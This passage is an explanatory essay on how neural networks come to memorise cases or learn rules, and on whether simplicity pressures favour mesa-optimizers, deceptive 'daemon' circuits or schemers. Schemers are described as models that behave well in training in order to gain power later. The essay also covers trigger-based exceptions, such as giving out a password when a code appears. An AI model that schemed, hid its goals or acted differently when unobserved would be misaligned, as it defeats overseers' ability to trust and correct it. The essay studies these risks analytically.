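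Too much regularisation can prevent a network from learning the rule. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that networks with only 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a strength of 0.1 and none at a strength of 1. The choice of optimiser also matters. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks learned the rule in all five runs with a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With the same settings, networks trained by plain gradient descent did not even memorise the training answers, because weight decay shrank their weights almost to zero.

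The efficiency account is least complete for networks trained without weight decay. These networks sometimes grok, and Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is itself biased toward efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay is. That bias would not explain the finding in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) that a network trained without weight decay can learn to generalise and then lose the ability after about ten million steps on the same data.

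Long training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a rule, either. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million weights that trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of problem it had seen but solved none of 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7. This was a single run, and the held-out problems were all of one kind, which is a harder test than filling in random gaps in a table.

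### From arithmetic to language models

The small networks in these experiments see the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. A language model also needs many skills at once, and there are many partial solutions between a pure lookup table and a complete rule. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in language models too, but their explanation of the sudden change depends on there being no such partial solutions.

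Limited capacity may matter more than weight decay in language models. *How much do language models memorize?* reports on hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The models memorised specific texts until they reached capacity. With more data, they stored less about individual texts and generalised better. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it cannot keep a table of everything it reads, though it has room for many particular facts and phrases.

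In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, by examining ten versions saved during training. The model's error on some groups of text levelled off early, and its accuracy on related test questions rose later. The delay differed between groups and was longer for harder material, so the whole model did not change at a single moment.

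This is weaker evidence for a switch from table to rule than it may seem. The researchers count a text as memorised when the model's error on it stays low, but a model can have low error on a text it has never seen, which would count as generalising in the arithmetic studies. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so a sudden rise within a group partly results from the grouping. There was also no sign that the arithmetic heuristics in Pythia, described earlier, had replaced another method.

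The arithmetic experiments are therefore more useful for explaining why a model would learn a rule than for predicting when a language model will. If a critical size also exists for language models, it should apply to each pattern separately. A model trained on trillions of tokens could still rely on a few memorised cases for a pattern that occurs in only a dozen documents.

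## Which goals and behaviours count as simple

A model's behaviour, like its arithmetic, can come from stored cases or from something more general. An assistant that refuses to help with a burglary may have learned a response to requests of that kind, a rule against helping with crimes, or an aim that it pursues by comparing possible plans. In some well-known arguments about the risks of advanced AI, an aim plus a search for plans is the simplest of these, so training could produce it without anyone intending to. Whether it is the simplest depends on how simplicity is measured, because a short search program can require an enormous circuit.

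### The compression argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search for outputs that score well on a learned objective. This objective may differ from the one that training rewards. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people pursue food, sex and friendship for their own sake, and many use birth control.

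The argument starts from tasks that need a complicated policy, meaning a complete specification of what to do in each situation. Training tends to select less complex models, which favours compressing the policy, and search is a very effective way to compress it. Chess has far too many positions for a model to store a move for each, but the model can instead store a single method that works in all of them, which is to look ahead through possible moves with the help of rules of thumb.

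Hubinger and colleagues add that strong enough compression could produce a search even when the training data do not vary. Their example is a model that has to output a path through one long maze. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest path has 2,000 steps and that a program that solves any maze takes 1,000 bits. Listing the direction of every step takes up to 4,000 bits, so a method that looks for the shortest program will choose the general solver, even though it has seen only one maze.

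By circuit size, however, the list of directions is simpler than a solver. The list needs no gates, because every output is a constant. A basic solver marks the entrance, then repeatedly marks each cell that an open passage connects to a marked one. This takes about eight gates per cell in each round, so 2,000 rounds over 10,000 cells take about 160 million gates, and tracing the path back takes more.

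A second argument does not rely on compression. Training can put its effort into tuning a model's responses or into building a search that the model runs for itself. Hubinger and colleagues measure this effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates that remain. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. A search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of training's bits. The remaining bits have to be divided among the N situations, so each situation gets

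(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000, and a search that adds 20 bits for each kind of situation uses up 5,000 of that. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits, while tuning plus search gives 520. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits and tuning plus search gives 25. Search helps once there are more than 250 kinds. This is a toy model, and it makes the strong assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. A rule that covers many situations at once would also avoid dividing the effort, without any search.

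The same work lists several reasons why training might not produce a search. A penalty on running time would favour working out rules of thumb in advance. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and a search may bring no benefit until much of it is built. Deep learning also sets each weight directly, whereas evolution specifies the brain indirectly through DNA, which rewards compact designs. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore uncertain how strong the effect is in real training.

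It is also unclear why a model with spare capacity would need to compress anything. *Inductive biases stick around* (Hubinger, 2019) addresses this question. As networks grow, their error on new data sometimes falls, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Every network beyond that size fits the training data, so Hubinger infers that the larger ones do better on new data because they are simpler in some sense. He doubts that simpler literally means a shorter program, since trained weights contain a lot of noise.

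In the comments, John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe, which are different properties. A tall square wave, for example, is short to describe but not smooth. Penalising large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while storing the weights less precisely shortens the description but doesn't smooth the function. Maxwell also pointed out that even if training does find compressible functions, and mesa-optimizers are compressible too, the functions it finds need not be mesa-optimizers. Another commenter reported that double descent disappears if training stops when the error on held-out data stops improving, which is the usual practice. Maxwell's objection seems more serious because it applies whatever the shape of the error curve.

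### Building the loop again at every layer

A search can be written as a short program mostly because it contains loops. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay posted in 2025, argues that a network cannot use loops this way. A gene can act countless times in a lifetime, so a single mutation may start a process that repeats. A network without loops has to unroll the search across its layers, and gradient descent has no mechanism for copying a useful set of weights from one layer to the next. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel within a layer, which does not help when each round of the search needs the result of the previous one.

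Ivan Vendrov reached a similar conclusion from the limit on computation. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce and computer time is plentiful. In an extreme case, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order is very short, but it takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten different items. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a computation whose number of steps and amount of memory are already fixed, so every step that a model uses to compare candidates is a step it cannot use to compute a better direct response. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce bundles of heuristics more often than searches. This argument resembles Belrose's reply to Hubinger about circuits of fixed size, described earlier, but it adds a reason why training would be less likely to produce search in particular.

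Vendrov made exceptions for randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut to learn and a search therefore takes few resources compared with the alternatives, and for future training methods, which might force information through a narrow channel, as DNA does. The argument also covers only systems that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. It doesn't cover systems like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference. A much more capable system of that type could still pursue a goal.

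John Wentworth disputed this definition and counted as search any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. People solving hard problems look for subproblems, analogies and useful abstractions, and rarely run through thousands of candidates. Such a search could take far fewer steps than Vendrov assumes. Vendrov thought this reasoning was not very search-like, and that the wider definition would also include methods that compute an answer directly, such as the standard procedure for solving linear equations. Part of this disagreement is only about the meaning of "search". But the compression argument needs a method general enough to replace many separate responses, and Wentworth is right that such a method need not be brute force.

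Experiments challenged the argument about loops more directly. Small, simplified transformers trained on linear regression problems learned to carry out a variant of gradient descent on the examples in their input, which counts as a search for good coefficients. A reader of the essay suggested that this can happen without coordination between layers, because one attention layer is already close to a single step of gradient descent, and if that step reduces the error, training strengthens it whether or not other layers do the same. The essay's author at first thought the experiments refuted its thesis, and agreed in the comments that networks could learn such algorithms more easily than the essay claimed. The author later decided that the thesis still held, because the result covered only a simplified transformer trained on very particular kinds of problems.

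The experiments are evidence about how easily training can find a loop, not about how much of the network the loop takes up. Each step of the learned procedure still occupies a layer. The experiments also involved fitting coefficients, which is very different from choosing plans to bring about some outcome in the world.

The loop objection has a larger gap for current language models. A model that writes out its reasoning applies all its weights again for every token, so a thousand rounds of search need no more weights than one. The essay accepts that models can compare several courses of action this way, but distinguishes this from a search inside a single pass. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to read the plan, since written reasoning is at least partly visible. It is a weaker objection to compression, because the weights that guide written reasoning can be as compact as the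 body of a loop.

Another reply is to measure simplicity by the share of weight settings that produce a behaviour, instead of by program length. This requires something like the conjecture that Bushnaq thinks is likely false for arbitrary network designs.

### Whether the smallest circuit can have its own aims

If short programs are dangerous because they can run for a very long time, small circuits might be safe. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question*, where he asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", meaning a system with its own goals that performs well because doing so currently serves them. He was fairly convinced that Solomonoff's method would run into daemons, and suspected that selecting only for efficient computation would not.

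His intuition is that a daemon wastes gates. At some point it has to work out whether to do the task well, and during training the answer is always yes. A circuit with that answer built in would be smaller and could never decide otherwise. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning may be mixed in with the useful computation, perhaps as thoroughly as in an encrypted program. No efficient procedure could then extract the smaller circuit, but as one commenter noted, the circuit only has to exist.

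Readers found cases that the question has to exclude. If the task is to predict the moves of a scheming opponent, any good circuit will contain something like that opponent. Wei Dai raised a less artificial problem. A small circuit meant to have many descendants might do better by aiming directly at food and allies than by working out each time how they help it reproduce. It would then keep pursuing them even where they no longer led to descendants. Christiano agreed, and limited his intuition to circuits that do the task as a means to some further end. So even if he is right, a smallest circuit could still have misdirected aims, though it would not be hiding them.

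Hubinger later argued that the smallest circuit can also be deceptive. He calls a circuit deceptive if it behaves harmfully in at least one situation because of how it generalises. His argument concerns tasks that involve learning, such as classifying a new image given some labelled ones.

Hubinger's argument begins with a collection of tasks and a required average score B. Let L be the smallest circuit that reaches B on average. Hubinger supposes that L works by learning, meaning that it searches for a model that fits the examples it receives and then runs that model. He also supposes that on at least one task, the model L finds is deceptive.

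The next step combines the collection into a single task that presents one of the original tasks at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score over the collection, so L is also the smallest circuit that reaches B on the combined task. The combined task sometimes presents the bad case, in which L runs a deceptive model, so the smallest solution to this single task is deceptive.

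Very little of the conclusion comes from the mathematics. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and would work equally well for any other behaviour. The proof also does not use the assumption that L searches. The assumptions about deception and search are meant to make it plausible that a smallest circuit behaves badly on some task. The argument therefore rests on two empirical claims: that for some varied collection of tasks, learning takes fewer gates than any other solution, and that this learning sometimes finds a deceptive model.

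Hubinger supports the second claim by noting that the fastest way to search for a model need not find the fastest model. A small learning circuit might search for simple programs because they tend to fit real data. The models it finds would then have any risks that short programs have, even if the circuit is as small as possible, because the size penalty applies only to the circuit and not to those models.

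Rohin Shah questioned the first claim. People use machine learning because they cannot write down a good policy directly, but a method that looks for the fastest solution could find one with the answers built in. Without a preference for short programs, learning has to compete with a giant lookup table, which can be very fast. In a predictable environment, the table needs only the single sequence of actions that works, rather than a response to every possible situation. For several tasks, a few if-statements could pick out the right sequence.

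Hubinger answered that circuit size counts width as well as depth, so it includes every row of a table, even rows that a given input does not use. Shah first replied that a machine could simulate a circuit one gate at a time, so running time and circuit size would be equivalent. He then withdrew this, agreeing that the fastest program and the smallest circuit are generally different.

Hubinger expects the table to be smaller than the learning circuit at first, but larger once the collection includes enough problems. If a learning circuit has a billion gates and each stored answer takes about one gate, the table is smaller for up to roughly a billion distinct problems. Varied learning tasks easily exceed that number, since ten training examples of 20 bits each can form 2²⁰⁰ different training sets.

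Even if learning takes fewer gates than the lookup table, it may not be the simplest solution. Shah also suggested a third kind, a set of very good heuristics that handle inputs directly without storing every answer or running a general learning procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found something like this in language models that do addition. Learning would have to take fewer gates than every such set, and nobody has proved that it does for a realistic collection of tasks. A later commenter under Christiano's question still calls Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer, and proposes that the inner search might be made to follow the same precautions as the outer one, but leaves open whether this could work.

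Christiano thought the question had little direct importance, because realistic training involves a strong preference for simplicity, for example through shared weights. Vendrov noted that gradient descent favours small weights while holding time and memory fixed, rather than minimising circuit size. The exchange is therefore more useful as a warning about trying to prevent deception by making models as small or fast as possible. This might remove some reasons for a model to deceive, but it would guarantee nothing about models that learn while they run.

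### What a goal costs in code and in parameters

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether simplicity favours schemers, models that behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith says that discussions of the subject often leave "simplicity" vague, and he separates two meanings. The first is how long a model's algorithm would be if someone rewrote it as code in a language such as Python. The second is how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith finds the parameter count more useful, partly because it does not depend on a choice of programming language. It is also clearly connected to reward, since parameters that one function does not need can be used for other functions that increase reward.

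The case for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well during training, so training can select the simplest of these goals. A model that pursues exactly what its developers intended must have that specific goal, even if a simpler one exists. Carlsmith, following Hubinger, treats a model's total complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world knowledge, its search method and its goal. If the models being compared differ only in their goals, a schemer takes slightly less code to specify.

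A schemer has to reason about what training rewards and when to stop cooperating. That reasoning may add nothing to program length, because a general planner can derive it each time and program length doesn't count the extra steps. In a network, though, the reasoning may need parameters of its own. The schemer is then simpler by parameter count only if its goal saves more parameters than the reasoning needs.

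Carlsmith also tries to put an upper limit on the saving. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer that replaced honesty with a goal requiring a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

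Even this estimate is probably too high, because a schemer still has to understand honesty in order to imitate it. Once a model has the relevant concepts, goals differ only in how many parameters it takes to use a concept as a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters over an average one, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals but that the difference may be very small.

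Whether a 50-bit difference matters depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. 50 bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity, and freeing 50 parameters would hardly raise its reward. Under the universal prior, though, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so 50 bits change it by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In Mingard and colleagues' small networks, each extra bit of complexity did roughly halve a function's probability. If something similar held for goals in large models, Carlsmith's 50 bits could be decisive. But switching programming languages can change a program's length by at least that much, which is a good reason not to trust program length for a comparison this close.

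According to Carlsmith, the strong version of the argument leads to an odd prediction. If training selects very hard for simple goals, and any long-term goal will do, the model should end up with the simplest one, even if it never came up in training. His example is a model that is trained to collect gold coins but ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He doubts this prediction, partly because it ignores the path that training takes. One could reply that goals which matter during training become easier for the model to use, but that would help the intended goal at least as much as a schemer's.

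### Four behaviours compared

An example with invented figures shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 40 bits describe an assistant's situation, the assistant chooses among 16 responses (4 bits each), and training covers 100,000 situations.

A table of responses to those situations takes 400,000 bits. At the rates used earlier for random answers, that is about 20,000 gates or 114,000 weights. Suppose a general rule that gives the same responses takes 3,000 bits as a program and 3,000 gates as a circuit.

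The third behaviour follows the rule except in one memorised situation. Recognising that situation takes 40 bits and the special response takes 4. A circuit needs 39 gates to check the 40 bits and up to 4 more to change the response.

The fourth is an objective with a search. Suppose the program takes 1,000 bits, including the objective, a way of predicting consequences and a loop. It considers every plan of five actions, about a million (16⁵) in total, and evaluating each one takes 2,000 gates.

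| Behaviour | Program length | Circuit size | Weights in a single pass | Weights with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 100,000 responses | 400,000 bits | 20,000 gates | 114,000 | 114,000 |
| General rule | 3,000 bits | 3,000 gates | 860 | 860 |
| Rule with one exception | about 3,050 bits | 3,043 gates | 870 | 870 |
| Objective with search | 1,000 bits | 2 billion gates | 300 million | 290 |

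The weight counts are based on 3.5 bits per weight, and the single-pass count for the search is also based on a separate set of weights for every plan. A transformer could need fewer, because it can use the same weights to evaluate plans at different positions in the text. But trained networks seem to need far more weights for a rule than 3.5 bits per weight suggests, as the experiments on modular arithmetic showed.

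The search is the simplest option when measured by program length, the least simple when measured by circuit size, and the simplest again if the network can loop. A better search that considered only a few hundred plans would still need more gates than the rule, but the gap would be much smaller. The dispute over what counts as a search therefore affects the ranking.

Whether the table or the rule is simpler depends on the number of situations, much like the critical dataset size in the arithmetic experiments. The table takes fewer bits than the rule for fewer than 750 situations, and fewer gates for up to about 12,700. Between those numbers, the rule is simpler by program length and the table is simpler by circuit size.

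By every measure in the table, the rule with a single exception is only slightly more complex than the rule alone.

Spare capacity does not rank the four behaviours, because all of them fit easily into a model with a trillion weights. Even the unrolled search would occupy only 0.03% of it. Room for a behaviour also does not mean training will produce it, especially under weight decay. Extra width does not add depth, so a search in which each step depends on the previous one may not fit into a single pass of even a very large network.

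How simple an exception is depends on how many bits specify its trigger and response, not on whether it is harmful. 44 bits could be enough to make an assistant answer one old riddle with a stock joke, or give out a password when a message contains a certain code. Harmless habits are probably very common, since training data are full of stock phrases, conventions and special cases. The small number of bits an exception needs is a reason to expect many small irregularities in a model's behaviour, but it does not indicate that many of them are dangerous.

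The contents of the exceptions depend largely on the data. A model can memorise a harmful response if someone puts examples of it into the training set, but the data don't support an exception that never affects an answer during training. A schemer's exception is harder to classify, because "behave differently when nobody is checking" requires a general way to recognise training, rather than one stored situation. If the model already has one for other purposes, using it may take few additional weights, but the check still takes computation on every input. Hubinger says this extra computation is why people had hoped that penalising running time would prevent deception.

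### Whether trained values act as rules

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on how widely the values it trained into older Claude models apply. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

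The direct training seems to have taught narrow responses that covered little beyond situations close to the examples. The training on advice looks more like it taught a rule, since its effect carried over from advising somebody to facing a dilemma oneself, which is quite a different situation. The comparison also suggests that the content of the training data can matter more than its similarity to the test. A lookup table only stores responses, but a model that learns why a response is right may be able to apply the reason elsewhere.

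The direct training did not carry over to the audits. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training reliably compresses many examples of good conduct into one principle, and equally hard to reconcile with the idea that it reliably produces a single objective governing everything a model does.

None of these results shows what form values take inside a model. Good conduct across many situations could come from one rule, from hundreds of overlapping heuristics like those Llama 3 uses for addition, or from a search with a good objective. Good conduct in only some situations could come from a table, from a rule that applies only under certain conditions, or even from a general planner that recognises some situations as tests. Scores on dilemmas and audits are compatible with all of these, just as correct sums are with both a complete table and a rule.

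Changing a model's internal activations could help show whether it searches for plans that serve an objective or looks up responses in a table. If it searches, altering its representation of the objective should change its behaviour in many unrelated situations, whereas altering a table entry should affect only the cases that use it. Such experiments are difficult even for sums of two small numbers, and nobody has a list of correct answers for values as there is for arithmetic.
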